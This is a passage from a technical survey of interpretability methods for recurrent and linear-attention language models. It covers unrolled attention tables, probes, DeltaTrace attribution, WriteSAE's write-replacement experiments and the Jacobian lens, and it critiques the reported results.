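Each token $i$ removes a share of the query's component along its key, and only the remainder, $r_{i-1}$, reaches older tokens. In a layer with a forget gate, $r_{i-1}$ is also multiplied by $\alpha_i$, or by a separate factor in each channel. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) notes that the delta rule's erasure matrices do not commute, so a token's weight depends on the order of later tokens as well as their keys.

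The table below shows the results of both formulas for the three-pair example from the section on the delta rule, with $\beta = 1$. The keys are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and the values are $(2,1)$, $(-1,3)$ and $(1,1)$. Each cell lists the weights on the three values in the order the head wrote them.

| Query | Additive rule | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.6 | 0.64, −0.48, 0.6 |
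| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0.8 | −0.48, 0.36, 0.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

For the query $(1,0)$, the delta-rule weights give $0.64\,(2,1) - 0.48\,(-1,3) + 0.6\,(1,1) = (2.36, -0.2)$, which is the read found earlier. Under the additive rule, a weight is negative only if its key points away from the query, but the delta rule produces negative weights here even though the keys and queries have no negative entries. The weights for this query sum to 0.76 instead of 1, so unlike softmax weights, they are not shares of attention.

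The delta rule allows a second exact table. Its state is also a sum of corrections stored at the original keys,

$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} u_i k_i^\top, \qquad u_i = \beta_i\,(v_i - S_{i-1}k_i),$$

so $o_t$ is the sum of the corrections $u_i$ with the additive weights $k_i \cdot q_t$. In the example, the third correction is $(0.6,-2.0)$, and the query $(1,0)$ returns $(2,1) + 0.6\,(0.6,-2.0)$, again $(2.36,-0.2)$. This table gives the second token a weight of zero, whereas the first gave it $-0.48$. The difference arises because the third write subtracted content that came partly from the second token. One table credits the subtraction to the token that supplied the content, and the other credits it to the token that made the correction.

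Neither table consistently predicts how the read would change if a token were absent. Without the third write, the read would have been $(2,1)$, so that write changed it by $(0.36,-1.2)$. The table of corrections gives this contribution, while the table of values gives $(0.6,0.6)$. Without the second write, the read would have been $(1.88,1.24)$. The table of values predicts this correctly, but the table of corrections does not, because it assigns the second token no effect.

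The two tables are related by a matrix equation. Put the corrections side by side as the columns of $U$, let $B$ be the diagonal matrix of write strengths, and let $L$ have the entry $\beta_t\,(k_i \cdot k_t)$ in row $i$, column $t$ when $i < t$ and zero elsewhere. The definition of the corrections then becomes $U(I + L) = VB$, and all the reads together are

$$O = V\, B\,(I+L)^{-1}\big(M \odot K^\top Q\big).$$

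The factors after $V$ form the delta rule's table of weights, and only the last of them remains under the additive rule. Chunked training uses the same algebra. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), which introduced Gated DeltaNet, writes a whole chunk's contribution to the state as a product of corrected values and keys. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) obtains the fully parallel form by treating the whole text as a single chunk.

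All these tables require the history of keys and values as well as the state. That history grows with every token, just as a softmax cache does. An auditor can recompute it from the text and the model's weights, but not from the state matrix alone.

### Implicit attention in gated models

Unrolling of this kind became an interpretability method in 2024. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, applied it to the original Mamba, whose update fades old content but has no delta correction. The weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is

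$$a_{i,j} = C_i \Big(\prod_{m=j+1}^{i} \bar A_m\Big)\bar B_j ,$$

where $C_i$ acts as a query, $\bar B_j$ as a key, and the product as the decay between the two tokens. There is no softmax, and the formula is exact.

Mamba computes a separate table for each channel, so it has far more tables than a transformer has attention heads. A small vision version has 384 channels per layer, while the comparable transformer has 3 heads. To map the image regions that influenced a classification, Ali and colleagues averaged the tables over the channels of each layer, added the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplied the results across layers. These maps scored comparably to maps from transformers of similar size on standard explainability measures. However, averaging can hide much of the information in individual channels, because a positive weight in one can cancel a negative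 weight in another.

Besides its recurrence, a Mamba layer has a short convolution, activation functions, an output gate and normalisation. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, added these parts to the table and derived similar tables for RWKV and Griffin, another recurrent design. The convolution becomes a matrix that spreads each token's weight over its neighbours. The other parts become diagonal matrices with entries computed from the same input. For example, SiLU multiplies $x$ by a sigmoid of $x$, so the method treats the sigmoid as a fixed number and $x$ as the input. In their experiments, the fuller tables explained Mamba better than tables built from the recurrence alone.

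The equation holds for the input that produced it, but changing a word would change the keys, gates and activations that are held fixed in the table. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge a related objection, made about transformers, that attention weights are not in themselves explanations. Above the first layer, a weight also connects positions whose vectors may already mix information from many tokens.

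### Reading from the value to the key

One can also apply the state in the opposite direction, starting from a value and looking for the keys that lead to it. For a direction $e$ in value space, the additive rule gives

$$S^\top e = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (v_i \cdot e)\, k_i .$$

The result is a sum of keys, each weighted by how well its value matches $e$. In the small memory, reading with the value $(2,1)$ gives $(5,1)$. This is mostly the correct key $(1,0)$ but includes some of $(0,1)$, because the two stored values are not orthogonal. If ten objects in a text are all "on the table", reading with that value gives a mixture of ten keys.

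Inverting the state does not solve the problem in general. The small memory is invertible, and $S^{-1}(2,1)$ is exactly $(1,0)$. But the inverse also maps $(1,1)$ to about $(0.57, 0.14)$, although the head never stored the value $(1,1)$ in this state.

*DART* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds value-side reads into a language model. Its layer runs an ordinary Mamba-2 recurrence and also keeps each token chunk's contribution as a separate matrix $S_c$. For each new token, the layer computes a direction $e$ from trained weights, decodes a "key" $S_c^\top e$ from every earlier chunk, and compares that key with a query. A softmax over the scores sets how much the layer reads from each chunk. With chunks of 256 tokens and a state dimension of 128, these matrices take up 75% less memory than a softmax cache, and the model recalls substantially more than plain Mamba-2.

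Although the method decodes something useful, it does not recover the key of any particular token. Apart from normalisation, the score for a chunk is

$$q \cdot (S_c^\top e) = e \cdot (S_c\, q),$$

so decoding a key and comparing it with the query gives the same number as an ordinary read followed by a comparison with $e$. The layer can choose a relevant chunk without any decoded vector matching an original key. It also relies on separate matrices for the chunks, which a standard recurrent model does not keep.

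*Dual DeltaNet* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with DART's, applies value-side reads to the complete state. It adds a second correction to Kimi Delta Attention. After the usual write, the layer selects some features of the current value, finds the combination of keys at which the state now holds them, and moves that combination toward the current key. Models with up to a billion parameters performed best overall with this correction, especially on needle tests. Qian, Zhang and colleagues caution that a value-side read does not generally recover semantic keys, because linear attention is designed to map keys to values. They use these reads to find where value features are distributed across the state, which is a more modest aim than listing the stored pairs.

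### What a probe can detect

A linear probe on the state's entries can predict a property of the text without reconstructing any pairs. In *S0 Tuning*, Young (2026) used the Gated DeltaNet states of Qwen3.5-4B to predict whether the model would solve HumanEval programming problems. He recorded the states at the last token of each prompt, reduced them to 64 dimensions and trained a logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation. The best recurrent layer gave an ROC-AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the best layer of the residual stream.

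The difference between the two scores is weak evidence that the state is more informative, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and picking the best of many layers tends to inflate both scores. Young calls the difference descriptive. The states appear to contain information related to success, but the result does not establish how they store it.

To see why, write the probe's weights for one head as a matrix $W$. Under the additive rule, the head's contribution to the probe's score is

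$$\sum_{a,b} W_{ab} S_{ab} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i^\top W k_i .$$

The probe therefore sums one number per write and never has to find a particular key. Even when a head gives every token the same key, as in the earlier example, a probe could read the topic or difficulty of a problem from the running total of values. A probe can also combine state entries in ways that the head cannot. A single read with query $q$, followed by a measurement along an output direction $u$, corresponds to the rank-one matrix $W = u q^\top$, but a trained probe can have a higher rank.

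The property that a probe predicts also matters. The prompt doesn't state whether the model will solve a problem, so no token could have written that to the state as the value of a key. Yarden and colleagues' probes of Mamba-2, by contrast, predicted a profession that the text stated. To test for key-value storage, a probe should take a key as an additional input and return the right value for keys it wasn't trained on.

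The main experiment in *S0 Tuning* shows that a state can be useful without containing pairs from any text. Young froze the model's weights and used gradient descent to train only the initial state of each recurrent layer, which is normally zero, on about 48 correct programs. The model then solved 72.2% of 84 held-out problems, up from 48.8%. The trained matrices' direct effect on predictions had almost disappeared by the end of the prompt, yet in one run 23 of 27 newly correct programs differed from the original output in their first character. Unrolling a read in this model leaves a term $S_0 r_0$ after the first token, and the table cannot assign that term to any token.

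### Dividing a prediction among tokens

The unrolled weights assign credit only to the tokens that supplied values, but other tokens also affect what the model retrieves. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names a playwright and a composer, and a question about "the author of the play". Those words help determine what the model looks up, although the name itself comes from the passage. *DeltaTrace* tries to divide the credit among both kinds of token.

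The method runs the model twice on a fixed response, first with the original prompt and then with the words under study replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. The goal is to explain the difference between the response's log-probabilities in the two runs. Ordinary gradients describe only tiny changes, so Liang and colleagues replace them with slopes computed from both runs and pass these slopes backwards through the network.

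For a product of two factors, the method credits each factor with its own change times the average of the other factor's old and new values. Suppose one factor changes from 2 to 4 and the other from 3 to 5, so that their product rises from 6 to 20. The first factor gets 2 × 4 = 8 and the second gets 2 × 3 = 6, which add up to the full change of 14.

A Gated DeltaNet layer has several such products, because the forget gate multiplies the old state, the key reads from it, the write strength scales the correction, and the query reads the result. The method traces the changes through the whole recurrence twice, swapping the roles of the two runs the second time, and averages the outcomes. It assigns credit to the values, keys, queries and gates, then passes that credit to the tokens that produced them. Each token gets a positive or negative score, and the scores add up to the measured difference.

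This sum is exact by construction, so it cannot show that the division is right. Splitting the joint effect of two factors unequally would give the same total. To test the scores, Liang and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens first and measured how quickly the probability of the response fell. They used the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and compared the results with FlashTrace, an earlier attribution method. A lower deletion score means the probability fell faster, and "evidence found" is the share of the relevant text that appears among the top-ranked tokens.

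| Task | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace | Deletion score, FlashTrace | Deletion score, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key with two values | 60.5% | 83.5% | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| One key with eight values | 22.3% | 26.4% | 0.251 | 0.221 |
| Two keys | 52.9% | 71.9% | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Eight keys | 10.7% | 14.6% | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | 58.3% | 95.8% | 0.215 | 0.147 |

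The first four tasks allow 10% of the tokens in the ranking. HotpotQA allows 30% and counts an example only if every supporting fact is included. DeltaTrace had the better deletion score on nine of the 13 tasks. Three of the four exceptions were the tests with several keys, even though DeltaTrace found more of the relevant text in all three.

These tests support the attribution for the model as a whole, but they provide little information about the part that passes through the recurrent states. Nazari and Rusch's pruning results suggest that the softmax layers of Qwen3.5 may carry most of the evidence in these retrieval tasks. DeltaTrace could rank the tokens well even if its rules for Gated DeltaNet divided the credit poorly. Running the same deletion test on a purely recurrent model would be a more direct check.

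### The matrix compared with the cache

A softmax cache avoids the factorisation problem because it stores each token's key and value separately. Given a query, one can compute every attention weight from the cache alone, and each weight is positive and belongs to one position. The individual vectors still need interpretation. Adding the same vector to every key leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so a key has meaning only in relation to the other keys and the queries.

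Some researchers argue informally that softmax attention is easier to interpret than Mamba or Gated DeltaNet because its cache is already divided by token, while a recurrent state superimposes everything in one matrix. One reply is that nobody yet knows which is easier, because researchers have spent far more time on softmax attention, and that keys and values are not a bottleneck in the way the residual stream is, unless one considers the whole cache. A purely recurrent model, however, must pass everything it keeps from a long text through fixed-size states. This gives researchers a definite, limited place to look, although they still need a way to separate its contents.

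Experience with transformers also suggests that separate entries solve only part of the problem, because attention weights are not self-explanatory. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread tried to replace an attention layer with a wider one that imitates its output using many simpler heads. Training pushed each head's matrices toward low rank and, in some versions, made its attention pattern sparse. The researchers found some interpretable heads and reported partial progress.

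A different approach is to design the state to be readable. Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, argue that the memory in models such as Mamba is hard to isolate because its associative behaviour comes from learned state updates, without explicit key-value representations. Their alternatives store the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the recent input. The designer chooses the polynomials, so anyone with the coefficients can reconstruct an approximate history.

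One version adds a trained signal that allocates more of the memory's capacity to important moments. In a test where the model had to copy certain tokens and ignore others, the signal stayed low during the irrelevant tokens and rose at the ones to copy. Another version stores explicit key-value associations. As with Kohonen's memory, the contents are readable because a person fixed the format in advance. Goffinet and colleagues demonstrate this on synthetic tasks, so it is unclear whether such a memory could compete with a learned one in a large language model.

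## Can a single write be identified and replaced in a trained model?

A state matrix does not determine which pairs a head wrote, but a head may make similar writes across many texts. Someone who knew those recurring writes could look for them in a new state. Jack Young's *WriteSAE* tries to learn them with a sparse autoencoder, then tests whether a learned write can replace one the model made.

### Sparse autoencoders

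A vector inside a language model usually mixes many pieces of information, and a single entry rarely corresponds to any one of them. According to *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026), sparse autoencoders rewrite such vectors as sparse combinations of many features, meaning that only a few features have a nonzero weight for any given vector.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual equations for an input $x$:

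$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder computes a list of coefficients $f$, normally much longer than $x$, and the function $\sigma$ typically sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by a fixed direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and sums the results. These columns form the dictionary. Training brings $\hat x$ close to $x$ while a penalty keeps most coefficients at zero. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients.

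Suppose the dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The vector $(1.2,1.6)$ equals 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, but it also equals twice the third, which needs only one coefficient. Sparse training favours the shorter description on the assumption that the data arose that way, which can be wrong. Researchers interpret a direction by looking at the texts in which its coefficient is nonzero.

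### A dictionary of rank-one matrices

An ordinary sparse autoencoder could treat a state of 128 by 128 entries as one vector of 16,384 numbers. Its dictionary entries would then be arbitrary matrices, whereas a write is an outer product. Young therefore restricts each entry to an outer product $\hat v_i \hat k_i^\top$, with a value part $\hat v_i$ and a key part $\hat k_i$:

$$S_t - M \;\approx\; \sum_{i \in \text{top } 32} c_i\, \hat v_i \hat k_i^\top .$$

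Here $M$ is the head's average state, and the encoder keeps the 32 largest coefficients $c_i$. Each entry takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384. The restriction raises the reconstruction error by 4% to 8% in two of the layers studied and by 75% in a third.

The fourth version of *WriteSAE* focuses on the Gated DeltaNet heads of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model. Young recorded the heads' states on 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens each. Most detailed results come from head 4 of layer 9. The dictionary for this head has 2,048 entries, of which only 316 were active on held-out text. Young divides these into 222 "registers", which resemble individual writes of the model, and 94 "bundles", which do not.

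Resemblance is measured by the cosine between two matrices, each treated as a long vector. For two outer products, this equals the cosine between the key parts times the cosine between the value parts. Registers have a mean cosine of only 0.26 to the model's writes at the positions where the registers are active. Three example registers have higher cosines, at about 0.39, 0.55 and 0.73. They are active at punctuation next to list numbers, in the continuation of factual statements, and on fragments of newly introduced names.

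The dictionary learns from states that each combine many writes. Its training objective does not reward an entry for matching the current token's write, so the outer-product form allows a match but does not ensure one.

### The replacement test

At a position where some entry has the largest coefficient, Young takes the state just after the model's write and makes three altered copies. In one, the learned write replaces the model's:

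$$S_t \;\to\; S_t - \beta_t v_t k_t^\top + c_i\,\hat v_i \hat k_i^\top .$$

In another copy of the state, the model's write is removed without a replacement. The last copy contains a random outer product with the same coefficient $c_i$. The rest of the model then runs on each of the three copies and on the unaltered state, which gives four probability distributions over the next token.

Young compares distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If $p$ is the altered distribution and $p_0$ the original one,

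$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{p_0(w)},$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For two tokens that start at 50% each and move to 80% and 20%, it is 0.19 nats. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since exchanging the two distributions changes this result to 0.22.

The table gives the median divergence in nats for one head in each of three layers.

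| Layer | Positions | Learned write | Deletion | Random write | Learned write beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned write came closer to the original output than deletion did at 92.4% of all 4,851 positions. At 89.5%, the learned write did best and the random one did worst. The layer-9 positions involve only a few entries, mostly registers, so a wider sample of 87 entries from the same head is more representative. The rate in that sample averaged 89.8%. Young repeated the test on the other heads of layer 9. One of the 16 had no active entries to test, and the remaining 15 averaged 89.3%, ranging from 82.6% to 93.2%.

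The effect is therefore not limited to one head of this layer, but the learned write is a poor substitute for the original. In the wider sample, the most likely next token still changed about 40% of the time after replacement, compared with roughly 65% to 70% after deletion. A median of 0.40 nats is about the size of the change when two equally likely tokens move to 91% and 9%.

The random control is also easy to beat. It removes the model's write and adds an unrelated disturbance to the state, so it should usually do worse than deletion. Inserting the head's average write, or an entry that was active at another token, would test whether the learned write contains anything specific to the current token.

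The reported sizes of these effects are also inconsistent. *WriteSAE* elsewhere gives the median divergence for registers as 0.0004 to 0.0007 nats, roughly a thousandth of the value in the table, and reports that the most likely token stayed the same in all those cases. The paper describes the small figures as medians for each entry and the large ones as medians over pooled positions. But in its wider sample, the median gain over deletion for each entry is about 0.6 nats, so the averaging method cannot easily explain the difference. Until someone resolves this, the order of the three conditions is more trustworthy than the magnitudes.

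### Beating deletion without matching the write

If the learned write succeeded because it resembled the original, entries with higher cosines should do better. Let the model's write have length one and let a learned write have length $c$ and cosine $\rho$ to it. After the replacement, the squared error in the state is

$$1 + c^2 - 2c\rho .$$

Deletion leaves an error of 1. The learned write, with strength $c$ and cosine $\rho$, leaves a smaller error only if $c < 2\rho$. The best strength is $c = \rho$, which reduces the squared error by a fraction $\rho^2$. This reduction is 7% for a cosine of 0.26 and at most 0.25% for a bundle, whose cosine is below 0.05.

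Bundles still beat deletion 89.0% of the time, compared with 91.4% for registers, a difference that could be due to chance. The median improvement in divergence was 0.58 nats for bundles and 0.68 for registers. Resemblance to the write therefore explains little of the success. An entry could match the write poorly overall but well in the few directions that later queries use, though the paper does not test this.

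The deletion condition may be part of the answer. Young's test removes only $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$, so the delta rule's erasure at the current key remains. Suppose a memory holds $(2,1)$ at the key $(1,0)$ and the text repeats that pair, with full write strength and no decay. The delta rule changes nothing, because it erases the value and writes it back. Young's deletion keeps the erasure but removes the write, so the value is lost. An entry learned from whole states may restore some of the erased content, regardless of what the current token wrote. A better baseline would cancel the whole correction, $\beta_t(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)k_t^\top$.

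This cannot be the full explanation, since a similar test on Mamba-2, which has no erasure step, gave a rate of 88.1%. But a simpler baseline on Gated DeltaNet also suggests that the inserted matrix need not represent the current write. Young trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on states, took its reconstruction of the whole state, and kept only the strongest singular direction. Inserting that direction beat deletion at 91.36% of the layer-9 positions, compared with 91.25% for the learned writes. Young suggests that forgetting leaves the state dominated by one direction, which both methods find. If so, the methods have recovered a prominent feature of the state, which is easier than separating one write from the others.

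How well a replacement works also depends on its strength. At its normal coefficient, one bundle, F87, did better than deletion about 94% of the time. Scaled up to the length of the model's own write, it produced about 13 times as much divergence as deletion. The three example registers produced divergence close to deletion's at that length.

### Predicting the effect on a logit

If a write is a stored association, the update rule should predict how adding one changes later outputs. Take a Gated DeltaNet head and add $\varepsilon\,\hat v\,\hat k^\top$ to its state at token $s$. As long as the text stays the same, the layers below produce the same inputs, so the head computes the same later keys, values and gates with or without the addition. Subtracting the two runs cancels all later writes and leaves

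$$\delta S_t = \alpha_t\,\delta S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top), \qquad \delta S_s = \varepsilon\,\hat v\,\hat k^\top .$$

As with any earlier write, later tokens change only the key part. If the later keys hardly overlap with $\hat k$, the erasures can be ignored and only the forget gates remain:

$$\delta S_t \;\approx\; \varepsilon \Big(\prod_{j=s+1}^{t}\alpha_j\Big)\, \hat v\,\hat k^\top .$$

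A read with the query $q_t$ then changes by this decay factor times $\varepsilon\,(\hat k\cdot q_t)\,\hat v$. The head's output projection $W_O$ carries the change into the residual stream. Let $u_T$ be the output direction of token $T$, the vector whose dot product with the final residual stream gives the token's logit. The predicted change in that logit is

$$\Delta \ell_T \;\approx\; \varepsilon \Big(\prod_{j=s+1}^{t}\alpha_j\Big)\,(\hat k\cdot q_t)\,(u_T\cdot W_O\hat v).$$

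With $\varepsilon = 1$, fifty tokens at a gate of 0.99 multiply the addition by 0.61. If the other two factors are 0.3 and 0.2, the logit rises by 0.04. Each approximation can change this estimate considerably. With random keys of 128 entries and full-strength writes, erasure alone would remove about a third of the addition over those fifty tokens. The formula also leaves out the head's normalisation and output gate, and the effects of later layers.

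*WriteSAE* writes states as sums of $k v^\top$, the transpose of the convention here, so the first factor of each dictionary entry is its key part and should multiply the query. The paper's printed formula instead multiplies the query by the second factor and the token's output direction by the first. Both factors have 128 entries in this head, so the swap causes no dimension mismatch. The paper's derivation makes the same swap when it reads the state as $S_t q_t$, which requires the values to lie along the rows.

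The printed formula also omits the output projection, $W_O$. Without it, the dot product is undefined, because one vector has 128 entries and the other is an output direction in the wider residual stream. An appendix includes the map from the head's output to the final residual stream, but then replaces it with a scalar. These errors may only be in the notation, since Young's later edits do use the output projection.

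### A close fit and a weak one

Young reports a median $R^2$ of 0.98 between predicted and measured logit changes. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average measurement.

The main text says that the formula has no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, Young fitted one number by least squares for every combination of prompt, dictionary entry and token. That number can absorb the gates, the output projection and the effect of all later layers. Because it is fitted separately for each combination, the formula predicts little more than that doubling the addition doubles the effect, which is true of almost any small change to a smooth network. The fit was also good only for the most likely tokens. For the token ranked fiftieth, $R^2$ was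 about 0.05.

A more demanding test covered 2,000 combinations of entry, token and context, with one edit to the state in each. The formula predicted the direction of the logit change correctly in 84.6% of cases, but it predicted the size poorly. The correlation between predicted and measured size was 0.16 and the pooled $R^2$ was $-0.06$, even though the median ratio of measured to predicted change was 1.08. Young attributes the poor size predictions to differences in scale between contexts.

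### Edits to generated text

To raise the probability of a chosen token $T$, Young sets the value part of a write to the direction

$$v_T^* = \frac{W_O^\top u_T}{\lVert W_O^\top u_T\rVert}$$

and adds the write at three consecutive positions. The model then generates 20 tokens, always choosing the most likely one. For tokens that the unedited model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the results were as follows:

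| Size of each edit, relative to the model's own write | Continuations containing the token |
|---|---|
| No edit | 33.3% |
| 1.5 times | 66.7% |
| 3 times | 100% |

Across all four groups of target tokens, the share of trials in which the target appeared rose from 8.3% to 25.0% at three times the normal edit size, then fell to 16.7% at six times. Each percentage comes from 300 trials. The target appeared in only one group. In the other three, it never appeared at any edit size, although the edits moved such tokens up by thousands of ranks. These tokens were unrelated to the context, and most began below rank 10,000.

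The trials were probably far from independent. All the percentages in the table are exact multiples of one third, which is unlikely for 300 separate outcomes at three different settings. The full experiment used 30 prompts, five starting positions and eight target tokens. If the targets were divided evenly, each group contained only two.

This experiment does not depend on what the state already contains. Young computes $v_T^*$ from the model's output weights, so any read that returns it tends to raise the logit of $T$. The edit should have a similar effect on an empty state, or in a head that never stores anything about that token. The experiment shows that an experimenter can add content to the state that later layers act on. To show that an experimenter has read the state's contents, an edit would have to remove an association found there, such as one between a named object and its location,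 and change the model's answer about that object without changing its other answers.

Young came closer to replacing a write by deleting the model's own write at 150 positions where an entry called F412 was active. The median log-probability of one token fell by 0.116 nats, which lowers its probability by about 11%. But Young had selected that token because its log-probability fell most when F412's writes were deleted, and its median rank was about 68,000 before the edit. At 150 positions where F412 was inactive, adding the learned write had no significant effect, even at four times its normal strength.

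The remaining edit amplifies existing dictionary entries. Young looked for entries that were more active at sentence boundaries than elsewhere and increased their coefficients in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B during generation. The table gives the average number of line breaks in 400 tokens across 40 prompts.

| Entries amplified | Strength | Line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.8 |
| Sentence-boundary | 2 times | 12.7 |
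| Sentence-boundary | 5 times | 11.2 |
| Sentence-boundary | 10 times | 13.4 |
| Random | 10 times | 19.0 |

The drop in line breaks at five times strength remains statistically significant after correcting for the four strengths tried. Random entries raised the count, though Young ran that control only at the highest strength. It is less clear what the entries represent. The dictionary came from the 0.8-billion-parameter model, and there is no reason to expect a separately trained model to use the same key and value coordinates. It is also not obvious why strengthening sentence-boundary features should produce fewer line breaks. A similar attempt with proper nouns, in another layer of the same 4B model, did not change the rate of capitalised words.

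### Where replacement fails

The dictionary entries change with the random seed. When Young repeated the training with different seeds, fewer than 1% of the entries reappeared with a cosine similarity above 0.9, although the numbers of registers and bundles stayed similar. An entry is therefore one of many possible descriptions of the same states, and cannot count as *the* write that a head uses for newly introduced names.

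Ordinary sparse autoencoders also vary between runs, but perhaps less. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared dictionaries trained with different seeds on a vision model. Several common designs scored between 0.67 and 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement. The comparison with Young's results is only suggestive because both the model and the measure differ.

In other heads and models, replacement often did no better than deletion. The table collects Young's results, with the median cosine for registers.

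| Model and head | Cosine of registers to writes | Learned write beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet 1.3B, layer 12, head 8 | 0.997 | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9, head 4 | 0.262 | 90% |
| RWKV-7 1.5B, layer 12, head 0 | 0.180 | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, layer 12, head 8 | 0.152 | 48% |
| Gated linear attention 1.3B, layer 12, head 0 | 0.110 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-27B, layer 32, head 16 | 0.085 | Not reported |
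| Mamba-2 370M, layer 24, head 0 | 0.058 | 88% |

The DeltaNet head had the closest match to the model's writes. Only six of its entries counted as registers, but all six were nearly identical to writes. Its result was still at chance, although the loosest match gave one of the best results. All three conditions came out in the expected order at 17.7% of positions, close to the one in six expected from a random ordering. Young attributes the failure to the single direction that, as the previous section noted, dominates this head's state and resembles the average of past writes.

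The failure in the 4B model is harder to explain, because it has the same type of layer as the 0.8B model and its dictionary had the lower reconstruction error. Young concludes that reconstructing states well does not guarantee a match to individual writes, and proposes training the dictionary directly on that match. An appendix to *WriteSAE* reports success rates above 89% across the Qwen3.5 models, but the 48% rate in the 4B head contradicts this. Young has published the code and the trained dictionaries, but there appears to be no independent replication so far.

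### The rank of the write

Young attributes the differences between architectures to the form of their writes. In this account, Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet write rank-one matrices, RWKV-7 writes rank-two matrices, and Mamba-2 and gated linear attention make "diagonal" updates. Rank-one entries should then align best with models that write rank-one matrices.

The equations for gated linear attention and Mamba-2 do not support this division, because both models write matrices of rank one. Gated linear attention adds $v_t k_t^\top$ to its state, and Mamba-2 adds the same product scaled by a gate. Tan and colleagues describe a Mamba-2 head as a matrix state with a single decay factor and relate it to linear attention. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) groups Mamba-2 and gated linear attention together as models whose matrix states decay and then take in the current token. The confusion may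 come from the diagonal matrix that applies decay in gated linear attention, but that matrix acts on old content and is not part of the write.

*WriteSAE* is also inconsistent about the form of the Mamba-2 update. It gives the update as a diagonal matrix times the token's input, but the tested head's state is 128 by 64, and a diagonal matrix of size 128 cannot multiply an input of 64 entries. For the random control on Mamba-2, however, Young forms an outer product.

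DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, gated linear attention and Mamba-2 all write at rank one, so rank cannot explain the differences between them. The measured cosines also do not follow Young's classification, since gated linear attention has a higher cosine than the largest Qwen model. RWKV-7 does differ in rank, because it erases at one key and writes at another, but a single head is weak evidence that rank has an effect. Model size, the strength of forgetting and the choice of head also vary between the rows of the table, and the Mamba-2 dictionary used a different form of entry. A fair comparison would require training models that differ only in their update rule and testing many heads in each.

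### Reading concepts from the whole state

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, instead look for concepts in the states of several Mamba models without trying to isolate any write. To build their "Jacobian lens", they measure how small changes to each entry of the state affect the final residual stream, and average these derivatives over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Multiplying a state by the averaged matrix gives a vector in the final residual stream, which the model's output weights turn into a ranked list of tokens.

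The tests use prompts in which the model must infer a concept that the text does not name. For instance, to say what lies north of the state that contains the Space Needle, it may first have to identify Seattle. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the concept appears nearer the top of the list. In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, reading the states gave higher scores than reading the residual stream on all six kinds of task. On prompts like the Space Needle one, the scores were 0.56 for the states and 0.48 for the residual stream. On arithmetic that depends on the order of operations, they were 0.80 and 0.46. The method did badly on poetry, scoring 0.10 against 0.05 for a control with scrambled state entries.

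Because the lens is a fixed linear map of the state, it can indicate that "Seattle" is present but, like the probes of the previous section, cannot find the key at which a head stored it or the token that wrote it. It avoids the unstable dictionaries of *WriteSAE* because it does not identify individual writes.

Wang and Reid also edited states, moving them away from one concept's direction and towards another's, with random edits of equal size as controls. Editing the recurrent state alone could change which concept the model named. The results were much less reliable when a question required a further step. In one example, the edit replaces Brazil with Mexico as the unstated intermediate concept, so the correct answer becomes "Spanish". In such cases, the edited models often produced the new concept instead of the answer that follows from it.

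## Do trained layers do anything that the memory account leaves out?

The delta rule corrects the state at keys, but a head's output is a read at a query. After a full-strength write with a unit-length key, the state returns exactly $v_t$ at $k_t$. The output for the same token is $S_t q_t$, and the error that the rule reduces does not contain $q_t$ at all. Take the small memory of the earlier sections and overwrite the value at $(1,0)$ with $(0,4)$:

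$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The state now returns the right value at both keys. A query of $(0.6,0.8)$ still returns $(-0.8,4.8)$, which is neither stored value. Only training the slow weights can make queries match keys, and it does so only as far as that helps predict the next token.

### Correcting the state at the query

*Q-Delta* (2026) adds the query's read to the correction. Without its forget gate, the rule is

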